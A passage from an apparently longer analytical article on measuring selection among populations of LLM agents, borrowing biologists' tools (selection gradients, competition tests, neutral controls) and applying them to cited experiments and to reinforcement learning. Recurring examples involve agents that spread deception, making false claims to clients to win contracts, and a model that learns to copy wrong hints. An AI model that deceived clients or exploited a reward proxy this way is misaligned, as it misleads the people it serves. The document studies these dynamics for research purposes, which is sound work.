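A trait can decline while selection directly favours it. If the gradient for accuracy were +0.2 instead of zero, accuracy's differential would be 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.2. Something similar happened in one of Lande and Arnold's examples, a sample of 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive (figures reproduced in Holsinger 2017, *Selection on multiple characters*). Thorax size had a differential of −0.06, so survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole sample. But its gradient was +0.58, so a large thorax helped a bug of given wing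 size to survive. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and wing size had a gradient of −0.74. Selection on wing size therefore contributed 0.71 × (−0.74) = −0.53 to the thorax's differential, which nearly cancelled the direct advantage.

A gradient of −0.5 would be strong selection compared with what is typical in nature. Svensson cites a survey in which gradients averaged 0.16 in absolute value, and a later analysis suggesting that the average could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. Sampling error inflates such averages because a true gradient of zero almost never produces an estimate of exactly zero, and it will have the same effect in small populations of agents.

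The regression needs only the parents' traits and descendant counts, so it measures selection but not how much of the change the descendants inherit. To predict the inherited change, biologists multiply the gradients by **G**, the covariance matrix of the heritable parts of the traits. Suppose accuracy and token use have a covariance of 0.8 as measured, but their heritable parts have a covariance of 0.4. Accuracy in the next generation then falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, provided that the mutation operator adds no bias.

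### What defeats the regression

A gradient accounts for only the traits included in the regression. Suppose speed has a gradient of +0.5, deception has no effect on fitness, and the two correlate at 0.6. If the company never recorded speed, a regression on deception alone would give deception a gradient of +0.3. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off in which covariances with fitness include the effects of unmeasured traits but cannot separate direct from indirect selection, while gradients can separate them only for measured traits.

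Measuring a trait badly causes a similar problem. Suppose fitness depends only on accuracy, with a gradient of +0.5, and accuracy correlates with token use at 0.8 as before. The company measures accuracy on so few tasks that half the variance in its scores is noise. The regression then gives token use a gradient of +0.29 and accuracy only +0.19, because token use helps predict the part of true accuracy that the noisy scores miss.

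Including every available measurement to protect against this can hide a real cause. If deception wins contracts and contracts lead to copies, a regression that includes both deception and contracts won gives deception a gradient of zero, because deceivers have no further advantage among agents that won equally many contracts. Svensson shows several possible causal arrangements and points out that Lande and Arnold's regression assumes only one, in which each trait affects fitness directly. For AI agents, the obvious danger is including benchmark scores. If a system picks parents purely by score, a regression that includes the score will give every other trait a gradient near zero, even the traits that produce high scores.

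Close correlations between traits make the gradients imprecise. With 100 unrelated agents under the company's copying rule and true gradients of −0.5 and 0, the standard error of each gradient would be about 0.04 if the traits were uncorrelated. It would be about 0.06 at a correlation of 0.8, 0.12 at 0.95 and 0.27 at 0.99. At 0.99, it may be clear that agents high in both traits do badly, but not which trait is responsible. Dropping one trait reduces the standard error, but the remaining trait's gradient then includes the effect of the dropped one. It is better to add agents that break the pattern, such as terse but accurate ones.

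A linear regression can also attribute selection to the wrong trait when a trait's effect on fitness is curved. Suppose four equally large groups of agents use 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens per task. With each doubling, accuracy rises by ten points, from 50% to 80%, and relative fitness falls by 0.2, from 1.3 to 0.7, because customers dislike the cost. The regression attributes the whole effect to accuracy and none to token use, because fitness falls in a straight line with accuracy but in a curve with tokens. Replacing the token count with its logarithm corrects the mistake, provided accuracy varies somewhat among agents that use the same number of tokens.

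Lande and Arnold's full method adds squares and products of the traits to the regression to capture some curved effects. In the term ½*γz*², *γ* measures curvature, and a negative value may indicate that intermediate values of the trait do best. Regression programs report the coefficient of *z*², which is half of *γ*. A product such as *z*₁*z*₂ shows whether the effect of one trait depends on another, for example if false claims win contracts only when they arrive quickly. But with ten traits the regression has 65 coefficients, far too many for a population of 100.

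An agent's circumstances can affect both its traits and its fitness. Bolund, Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2011), in *Correlates of male fitness in captive zebra finches*, give the example of underfed young that grow up small and in poor health. Large adults then have more offspring even if size itself doesn't affect reproduction. According to *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, selection of this kind would produce no evolutionary response even if the trait were heritable.

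Agents that receive easy tasks will use few tokens and succeed often, which looks like selection for brevity. Biologists sometimes include an animal's condition in the regression, and task difficulty could be included in the same way. It is simpler to give every agent the same tasks, as Pilgrim and colleagues did within each round, or to assign tasks at random.

### Changing the trait

Svensson reports that two early critics, Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw, advised treating a gradient as a provisional hypothesis and testing it by experiment. For example, if male long-tailed widowbirds with longer tails attract more mates, females may prefer long tails, or healthy males may grow longer tails and attract mates for some other reason. Measuring more males would not settle which explanation is right without also measuring everything relevant about their health.

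Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, instead changed the tails, lengthening some with glued-on feathers and shortening others. He left the tails of one control group intact. In another, he cut the tails and glued them back at normal length to check whether the handling had an effect. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* explains that he measured success by counting nests with eggs or young in each male's territory. The males had not differed significantly beforehand. Afterwards, those with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest.

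Because Andersson set the tail lengths himself, a male's health could not explain the length of his tail. Males with shortened tails held their territories for as long as the others, which supports female choice over competition between males as the reason long tails are favoured. However, the experiment did not measure overall fitness, and a long tail might also shorten a male's life.

An experiment can detect the value of a trait that doesn't vary. If every agent checks its arithmetic, there is no selection gradient to estimate, however useful the checking is. Switching it off in half the agents would show what it contributes. The biologist Alan Grafen similarly objected that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know what a trait is good for.

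Beak size is hard to alter in a living bird, so biologists often have to rely on other evidence. Finches that survived a 1977 drought in the Galápagos had longer and deeper beaks than the population had before it. The selection gradients favoured heavy birds and deep beaks but gave no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it was correlated with the favoured traits. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* notes that an unmeasured trait could still be responsible, but also that deeper beaks can crack larger seeds, the kind that remained as the drought went on. For AI agents, the equivalent evidence would be logs in which clients explain why they chose a bid.

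### A competition test for agents

Microbiologists routinely compare two variants by growing them together. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) call competition between a mutant and its ancestor the classic approach. Measuring each strain's growth rate separately is easier, but it does not reliably predict which strain will win, especially if one feeds or poisons the other. Benchmark scores have the same weakness when agents affect one another's success, such as when one agent wins a contract from another by making false claims.

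In *Exploring the fitness benefits of genome reduction in Escherichia coli*, the researchers mixed two strains of bacteria in equal volumes and moved a sample to fresh medium daily for up to three days. They plotted the logarithm of the ratio between the strains against the number of generations and took the slope as the *selection coefficient*.

The company could do much the same. It would make two versions of one prompt that differ only in a line that encourages false claims, and start 50 agents with each. All 100 would compete under the usual copying rule, with the rewording model switched off so that copies are exact. If *M* is the number of deceptive agents, *N* the number of honest ones and *t* the number of rounds, the selection coefficient is

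*s* = [ln(*M*ₜ/*N*ₜ) − ln(*M*₀/*N*₀)] / *t*.

The test might produce these counts:

| Round | Deceptive agents | Honest agents | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 62 | 38 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 73 | 27 | 2.70 | 0.99 |

The natural logarithm of the ratio of deceptive to honest agents rises by 0.99 in ten rounds, so *s* is about 0.10 per round. Each round multiplies the ratio by e^0.10, or 1.105, so a deceptive agent leaves about 10.5% more descendants per round than an honest one.

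The share of deceptive agents would be a less convenient measure because its growth slows even when their advantage stays the same. At an *s* of 0.10, the share gains 23 percentage points in the first ten rounds, 15 in the next ten and 7 in the ten after that, while the logarithm of the ratio rises by the same amount each round.

One run of this size is not enough. If the company filled each place in the next round by a separate random draw, with deceivers slightly more likely to be drawn, drift alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value could easily be zero. Ten independent runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.02. The company should calculate the standard error from the differences between runs. Chance changes in one round carry over to the next, so a line fitted to a single run can look far more certain than it is.

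Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, point out that measurement error also grows in long runs as the losing strain becomes rare, because there are too few cells to count precisely. The company can count its agents exactly, but when only five honest agents remain, losing one or two by chance still changes the ratio a lot.

A bend in the line may show that the advantage depends on how common each type is. Deception might help an agent while most agents are honest, and stop helping once clients have learned to distrust all agents. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) shows that a selection coefficient can change with the proportions of the two types and the population size. The company can keep the population at 100 and start some runs with 10% deceptive agents and others with 90%. If *s* is positive when deceivers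 are rare and negative when they are common, the population will tend towards a mixture, and a test that started only from equal numbers could miss this.

The test also needs a control like Andersson's reglued tails. Microbiologists often use a genetic marker to tell two strains apart. *Pervasive gene deregulation underlies adaptation and maladaptation in trimethoprim-resistant E. coli* reports that its marker had no effect on fitness in any condition tested. Agents need no marker because they have identification numbers, but any rewriting of a prompt may affect its performance. The company can run the original prompt against a version with an irrelevant change as large as the one being tested, and *s* should then be close to zero.

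### Edits that change more than one trait

Even a one-line edit to a prompt may change several of a language model's traits, because the model takes the whole prompt into account when it writes each word. A line about false claims can also alter the tone, length and speed of its replies. Some of these links have a known mechanism. Pilgrim and colleagues switched off the model's separate thinking stage, so agents had to do their working in the text they produced, and an instruction to write less also removed some of the calculation. Token use and accuracy correlated at about 0.8 in all three versions of the experiment, including the one without selection, and they attribute the correlation to the model.

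Changing the model's weights can have wider effects because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Pilgrim and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave much more broadly, and that optimising for human approval produced flattery at the expense of accuracy.

The company should therefore measure other traits after every edit. Suppose the version without the deceptive line also replies more slowly. The selection coefficient *s* of 0.10 then combines the effects of deception and speed. Andersson avoided a similar problem by altering grown birds instead of the genes or food that shaped their tails. The company can likewise alter the replies instead of the prompt, by delaying those of the deceptive agents until both versions are equally slow. If *s* then falls from 0.10 to 0.02, most of the advantage came from speed, and with a standard error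 of 0.02 the false claims may have contributed nothing.

Some traits are harder to alter from outside without changing others. Deleting false claims from a finished message also shortens it, and a second model that replaces them with true statements may change the style. The company can instead try several edits that reduce deception by the same amount in different ways, such as a rule against false claims, an example of an honest pitch and a requirement to cite evidence. These edits will probably have different side effects, so if they all reduce fitness by about the same amount, the loss of deception is the likely cause, but if only one does, its side effects are the more likely cause.

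Some decisions call for measuring the combined effect. Managers who want to know how agents without the deceptive line would fare against the rest can use the original 0.10, because deleting the line will also slow the replies.

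## Experiments with selection switched off

A competition test with exact copies can show whether deceptive agents outcompete honest ones, but not how much of the rise from 10% to 30% would have happened without selection. Outside the test, another model rewords every copied prompt, and ten weeks of rewording might make the agents deceptive even if clients did not favor deceptive ones. Running the ten weeks again with selection switched off would test this directly.

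A *neutral control* is a run that keeps copying, alteration and turnover but makes survival and reproduction independent of the agents' traits. The company would still remove 20 agents every week and copy 20 others, and the same model would reword the copies under the same instructions, but the company would choose both groups at random rather than by contracts won. If deception again rises from 10% to 30%, rewording is enough to explain the rise, and if it stays at 10%, rewording explains none of it. If it rises to 22%, rewording accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and the other eight are a first estimate of what selection added.

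The company needs several neutral runs, because drawing lots causes drift. If the deception rates of individual agents have a standard deviation of ten points, drift typically moves the average by about 0.6 points in a week and about two points in ten weeks. It is as likely to lower the average as to raise it, so it largely cancels out across runs. The average of the neutral runs therefore estimates the effect of the rewording model, and the spread between them shows how far drift can move a population's average deception rate.

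Shuffling the descendant counts, the test for telling selection from luck, takes less compute than a neutral run, but it only looks for selection in the rounds that happened, taking the descendants as they are. In a neutral run, the effects of rewording also build up, because the model keeps rewording prompts it has already reworded.

A control can leave some selection in place by accident. If it picks parents at random but keeps an admission test like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, any trait that helps offspring pass the test will still spread.

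### Neutral runs in artificial life

Researchers who study evolution in simulated worlds have used such controls since the 1990s. Mark Bedau proposed running a "neutral shadow model" beside each simulation. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the one Standish built for Ecolab, a model of competing species. At every step, his program applied the real species' gains and losses in random order to a second, shadow set of species. The comparison showed how successful a species could become by luck. Real and shadow species looked nearly the same between 10 and 50 individuals, so adaptation was likely to explain a species' numbers only above 50. Other Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10.

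Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) ran a stricter version in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*. They used Polyworld, a simulated world in which agents controlled by small neural networks search for food, fight and mate. They let a population evolve normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. To keep turnover the same, they then restarted from the same conditions and forced a birth or death at each recorded time, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which agents died. They made ten such pairs of runs, of about 400 generations each, and measured the complexity of the activity in the agents' neural networks.

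Complexity rose faster with selection than without it for roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps. It then levelled off in most of the runs with selection but kept rising in the runs without it, which overtook them at about step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, complexity was significantly higher without selection, averaging around 0.33 compared with around 0.275 with selection.

The random runs suggest that selection on complexity had changed direction by the time complexity leveled off in the normal runs. Someone who saw only the normal runs would probably conclude that it had stopped. Yaeger and colleagues think that the agents had found a way of life that was good enough, and that selection then removed most departures from it. In the random runs nothing removed them, and complexity rose until mutation had switched on about half of the bits in the genome. So a neutral control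 is also useful when a trait has not changed, because selection may be holding it in place.

### What a language model does to programs without selection

Polyworld's mutations are random changes to bits. A language model that rewrites programs has been trained on a great deal of code and tends to favor certain changes, so its baseline may look quite different. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this baseline with selection removed. They asked a model to mutate a short program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. Every valid program became the parent of the next, regardless of quality. Only one program existed at a time, so there was no competition or drift among competitors, and any pattern had to come from the mutation operator.

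The programs steer an agent around a grid using conditions, loops, a few actions such as turning left, and sensors for walls, hazards and resources. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and how many different *skeletons* each chain visited. A skeleton is a program with its details blanked out, so "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard to the right, move forward" have the same skeleton.

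The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to run 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains the model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. The median was about 10 skeletons. For comparison, other chains used a traditional operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code. Those chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the small language allowed far more variety than the model usually produced. Many of the model's chains kept returning to earlier programs. In one of them, the model soon began alternating between two programs and did so for most of the run.

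The wording of the request had a large effect. Over 30 repeated chains, asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as the traditional operator produced. Asking for "a small mutation" led to an average of 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues found that even requests with nearly the same meaning could have very different results, which they could not predict from the wording.

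The variety of programs also differed between models. One Claude Sonnet 4 chain contained only six distinct programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced a new program at every step of its most varied chain. This part of the study ran each combination of model and wording only once, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

These results weaken two common kinds of evidence for adaptation. The rewriting model can make the members of a population more alike even if no type is more successful than another, so growing similarity does not by itself support the usual explanation that a successful type has taken over. Runs that share a rewriting model may also all arrive at the same design because the model tends to produce it. Biologists would normally see such agreement between independent runs as strong evidence that the design is useful, since random mutation is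 unlikely to hit on it repeatedly, but runs that share a model are not independent in this sense.

A baseline also can't come from another system. The company's neutral runs must use the same model and instructions as its normal runs, because changing a few words in the instructions could turn an operator that explores into one that repeats itself.

Gurkan and colleagues compared the text of the programs but never ran them. Programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, so the study does not show that rewriting pushes any behaviour in a particular direction. The study also used a single small programming language. To learn whether rewriting makes agents more accurate or more deceptive, researchers have to test the agents.

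### A market with a neutral condition

In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment with two simulated markets and a neutral control that had selection switched off. Each run began with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

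An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The rest depended on the market:

- **Accuracy priced.** A wrong answer cost 500 units, and tokens were free. A right answer therefore brought in 100 and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- **Tokens priced.** Each token of output cost one unit, and wrong answers cost nothing. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

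The program removed agents whose balance fell below zero. To replace each one, it picked a parent at random from the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation". The neutral condition had no money. The program removed two random agents per round and chose parents at random, and Claude rewrote the prompts in the same way.

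The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The rewriting model received one prompt and no results. Neither could have learned what the market rewarded and adapted to it, so payment could affect the population only by determining which agents survived and which became parents.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

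| | Accuracy priced | Tokens priced | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Selection explains only part of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market that priced accuracy. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where parents and removals were random, apparently because the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate, and agents with more elaborate prompts show more of their working. In the market that priced tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points from its starting level, which probably understates the effect of selection, since it ended 57 points below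 the neutral runs.

To decide which changes to attribute to selection, Pilgrim and colleagues compared each market with the neutral condition in the final round. Accuracy was significantly higher where accuracy had a price, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower where tokens had a price. Token use was also higher where accuracy had a price (443 tokens compared with 383), but this difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.21).

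The collapse of accuracy is an unusually clear case of hitchhiking. Biologists have to infer that a trait doesn't affect fitness, but here the researchers wrote the payment rule, and wrong answers carried no penalty when only tokens had a price. Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, close to the 0.82 across all agents. The neutral figure is more informative because selection can create correlations between traits, and the neutral condition had no selection.

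Part of the correlation may not be heritable. A neutral agent lasted about seven rounds on average, and some lasted only one. If an agent that lasted one round happened to write out its working in that round, it would have both high token use and a perfect score, but its descendants would inherit neither. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a heritable link because it built up as the program replaced one agent after another.

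The prompts are consistent with this explanation. In the final rounds, some agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

### Lineages lost by chance

In the neutral runs, an average of 13 of the 20 founding lineages had disappeared by round 25, although no founder had any advantage. Losing most lineages is therefore not in itself a sign of selection.

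The token market lost far more founder lineages than the neutral runs did. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Turnover was almost the same in the two conditions, so this difference is hard to explain without selection. The lineage counts show that some founders passed on an advantage, but not which trait provided it.

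Selection seems to have eliminated about half of the lineages that would otherwise have survived in the accuracy market, a much larger effect than the table's 5.1 lineages against 6.7 in the neutral condition suggests. The two counts are not directly comparable because the accuracy market replaced about 19 agents per run and the neutral condition 48, and each replacement can end a lineage. If a population of 20 replaces random agents with copies of random others, a standard calculation gives about six surviving lineages after 48 replacements, roughly as observed, and 10 or 11 after 19, about twice the accuracy market's 5.1.

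### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Each condition ended with 200 agents, 20 in each of ten runs. As in the shuffling test, close relatives do not count as independent observations. In a typical run of the token market, nearly all the final agents descended from one founder.

Drift can produce differences between populations that look like the result of selection. Suppose two neutral populations start from the same prompts, and by luck a talkative founder takes over the first and a terse one the second. A test comparing 20 agents from each would show a highly significant difference in token use, though neither population was under selection. Only further runs would show that the talkative founder takes over in some and the terse one in others.

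A formula from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. With *m* agents in each of *n* runs, and a correlation *ρ* between agents in the same run, the data are worth about

*nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent agents. With ten runs of 20 agents and *ρ* at 0.5, 200 agents are worth 19. With *ρ* at 0.9 they are worth 11, hardly more than the number of runs.

Pilgrim and colleagues used one average per run, so their comparisons between conditions rest on ten values against ten. Their test pairs every run of one condition with every run of the other and counts how often the first is higher. The accuracy market had higher final accuracy than the neutral condition in 84 of 100 pairings, and the token market did in 4. A larger population would have reduced drift within each run, but measuring how much the outcome varies between runs requires more runs.

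### A bias that ten runs can miss

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral runs. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is weak evidence that the rewriting model is unbiased. The uncorrected *p* was 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 tests, and if 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplied this *p* by three, to 0.117.

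Correcting for many tests makes sense when researchers want to claim an effect. In a control, however, the more harmful error is to miss a real effect, because researchers then mistake the operator's effect for selection. The correction makes such misses more likely. Pilgrim and colleagues sensibly do not rule out a bias, and they compare the markets with the neutral runs instead of assuming that the baseline is flat.

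Some of the rise in accuracy in the neutral condition may come from easier questions rather than from rewriting. All 20 agents in a run got the same problem each round, so a run's accuracy in round 25 comes from 20 answers to a single question. If the ten questions in round 25, one per run, were easier than the ten in round 1, accuracy would rise in every condition. This would not bias the comparison between conditions, because the researchers used the same questions in all three.

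Comparing each rewritten prompt with its parent would measure the bias more efficiently than comparing the first and last rounds. The neutral runs contain 480 rewritten prompts with known parents. Retesting parents and offspring on a large set of new problems would show how much accuracy an average rewrite adds. Each run would contribute 48 comparisons instead of one, although related pairs would still not be fully independent.

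### Why subtracting the baseline is inexact

The neutral condition replaced two agents per round so that its turnover would match or exceed that of the markets. Its turnover was close to the token market's but more than twice the accuracy market's, so its prompts were rewritten more often than those in the accuracy market. Between the first round and round 25, the average neutral prompt was rewritten about 2.4 times. The average in the accuracy market was about 0.9, assuming that the agents that became parents had been rewritten as often as the rest.

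If every rewrite adds the same amount, the neutral rise of 29 points works out to 12 points per rewrite. Rewriting would then account for about 11 points of the rise in the accuracy market, leaving about 46 for selection instead of the 28 that simple subtraction gives. By the same rough calculation, rewriting would account for about 28 of the 131 extra tokens and selection for 103. Selection may therefore have caused the fourth change as well, and the high turnover of the neutral runs may have hidden it. Replaying each market run's removals with the removed agents and the parents chosen at random, as Yaeger and colleagues did, would make turnover the same in both kinds of run.

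Even with equal turnover, the neutral runs might not show how rewriting affects accuracy under selection. Selection changes which prompts the model rewrites, and the effect of a rewrite may depend on the prompt. Suppose that each rewrite moves a prompt's accuracy a quarter of the way towards 70%. Prompts with an accuracy of 38%, as in the first neutral round, would gain eight points. In the accuracy market, where the parents might be 90% accurate, a rewrite would lose five points, and in the token market, where they might be 10% accurate, it would gain 15. Subtracting the rise seen in the neutral runs from the accuracy market's result would then remove a gain that the later rewrites in that market never produced.

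Subtraction is therefore only a first approximation, even with thousands of runs. The neutral control is still a sound test of whether selection acted, because if survival and reproduction had been independent of everything the agents could inherit, runs with the same turnover would differ from the neutral ones only by chance. To measure how much selection contributed, researchers need data on parents and offspring from the market runs themselves, which the transmission term of the Price equation uses. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their prompts, transcripts and code, so others could calculate this without running the markets again.

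The experiment is also narrow. It used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents never interacted. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the arithmetic task because they expected accuracy and token use to be linked, and they adjusted the mutation prompt, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. Their results show that market selection can change an unpriced trait, but not how often this happens in other settings.

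### Cooperation without a neutral control

An earlier experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a trend without this baseline. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a game in which, each round, an agent could give some of its resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short term by keeping what it has. No pair met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw how their partner had recently treated someone else.

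After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six newcomers replaced the rest. The newcomers wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores, and the game restarted. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of the three models had five runs. Cooperation grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average share of resources given away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

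One of several explanations Vallinder and Hughes considered is that Claude agents may start out more generous. In the three runs where Claude agents developed cooperation, they gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where they didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity to develop. With five runs, however, chance alone would make the three successful runs the three with the most generous starts one time in ten.

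Selection is another possibility, if generous agents end up richer because others reward them. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six of ten generations, which is about what coin tosses would produce. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. In the best GPT-4o run, selection favoured them in only two generations.

Finally, newcomers may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors and new GPT-4o agents often less generous, a pattern that a biased mutation operator would produce. They could not rule out such a bias, and said that a proper test would compare new agents against a fixed background population. Fixing the background matters because an agent's generosity depends on its partners. If the newcomers give more, survivors with unchanged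 strategies may give more in response.

A neutral control for this experiment would keep six agents at random, but some selection would remain because newcomers see the scores and can copy whichever strategy earned the most. Shuffling the scores among the survivors would prevent this selection. The instructions also describe the strategies as advice from the best-performing half. The control would have to keep that description, even though it would be false, because changing it could change what the newcomers write. This problem did not arise in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets because the rewriting model saw no results.

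### Deception that grows within agents

The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues is even further from a test of selection. For each of 50 invented contracts, every bidder had a private profile of its true abilities and costs. In one example, the first bidder was too slow for the client and the second too expensive, so both had a reason to lie. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders wrote, and the auditor, who compared their statements with the profiles.

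When the instructions had not mentioned deception, one revision raised the share of turns with deceptive content by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. When the instructions had explicitly allowed deception, the share of deceptive turns started higher and rose by 6 to 14 points.

The consistency across six models is good evidence that this kind of revision makes agents more deceptive, but it is not evidence of selection, because each agent had exactly one successor.

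Ying and colleagues call one version "neutral" evolution, meaning that the agents received no advice for or against deception. The agents still learned whether they had won, read the client's feedback and had to consider how to do better. This differs from a neutral control, in which success does not affect which agents leave descendants.

A useful control for this experiment would be to give the agents results from other agents' sessions, chosen at random. If deception rose just as much, the revision itself would be the cause, perhaps because models write more boastful instructions whenever asked to improve a sales pitch. If it rose less, the agents must have been learning from their own wins and losses.

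Researchers could add selection by putting 20 such agents in a population and copying the winners. The neutral runs would keep the revisions and the real feedback but choose at random which agents to copy and which to remove. If deception grew equally fast in both kinds of run, it would come from the way the agents revise their instructions.

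## Tracking traits during reinforcement learning

The sales company could also train the language model behind its agents by *reinforcement learning*. The model answers prompts, a program scores the answers, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. If deception rises during this training, the company can't test for selection by counting offspring, because each update replaces one model with a slightly different one.

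Soubki and colleagues therefore treat the model's possible answers as the population, and an answer's fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose a client asks for delivery by June, which the company can't manage, and the model has only three possible replies:

| Reply | Deceptive | Probability before | Probability after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, but we can do July." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
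| "Sorry, we can't." | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| "Yes, guaranteed." | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

If we weight replies by their earlier probabilities, average fitness is 1 and the covariance between fitness and deception is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, which equals the rise in the share of deceptive replies.

The two numbers must agree because the transmission term is zero for traits of the text. For these traits, the calculation cannot be used to test whether selection caused the change, because the choice of population guarantees that all of the change counts as selection. The calculation is useful because it gives every answer a fitness, which shows what kinds of answers the training made more common.

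### From three replies to a real model

A real model has far too many possible answers to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the covariance from a sample:

1. The earlier version of the model answers a set of prompts kept out of training, and the researchers score each answer for the trait.
2. They run each finished answer through both versions, read off the probability that each version assigns to that exact text, and divide the later probability by the earlier one.
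3. The covariance between these ratios and the trait scores is the predicted change.
4. Both versions then write fresh answers, and the difference between their average trait scores is the measured change.

The prediction would match the true change exactly if the sample covered every possible answer. Agreement in the last step therefore shows that the sample was large enough, not that a theory of training is correct.

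All their experiments used forms of *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers each prompt several times and the update favours the answers that beat the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

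Soubki and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality. The trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward, so any change in the trait was strictly hitchhiking. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when the correlation was negative. With samples of at least 64 answers per update, the method estimated the trait's total change over the run to within about 0.005. With smaller samples, the estimates were off by up to 0.024.

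The company could also regress the fitness values on several traits at once, such as deception and length, to obtain selection gradients for answers in the same way as for agents. Soubki and colleagues did not try this.

### Copying wrong hints

In the first experiment with a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five versions of the training, each prompt contained a hint such as "My guess is B", and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. Each version had three runs of 100 updates.

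A model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes pick the hinted wrong answer by accident. To correct for this, the researchers gave each of 512 test questions two different wrong hints, say B and D. They measured how often the model chose B when the hint was B and subtracted how often it chose B when the hint was D. The result is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

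Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with less accurate hints, or none, the effect of a hint was close to zero at the end of training. Averaged over the three runs, the estimate from the probability ratios differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every version.

Copying a hint that is right 90% of the time earns the reward 90% of the time, while guessing among four options earns it 25% of the time. Copying was itself a way to earn the reward, so this was selection *for* copying in Sober's sense. Soubki and colleagues instead present it as hitchhiking, since the reward took no account of hints.

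The evidence that copying spread because of its reward comes from comparing the versions. Matched runs used the same questions in the same order and differed only in their hints, and copying spread only where it was rewarded more than guessing. The covariance is not evidence for this, because it would have been just as positive if copying had spread for some other reason.

### Features inside the model

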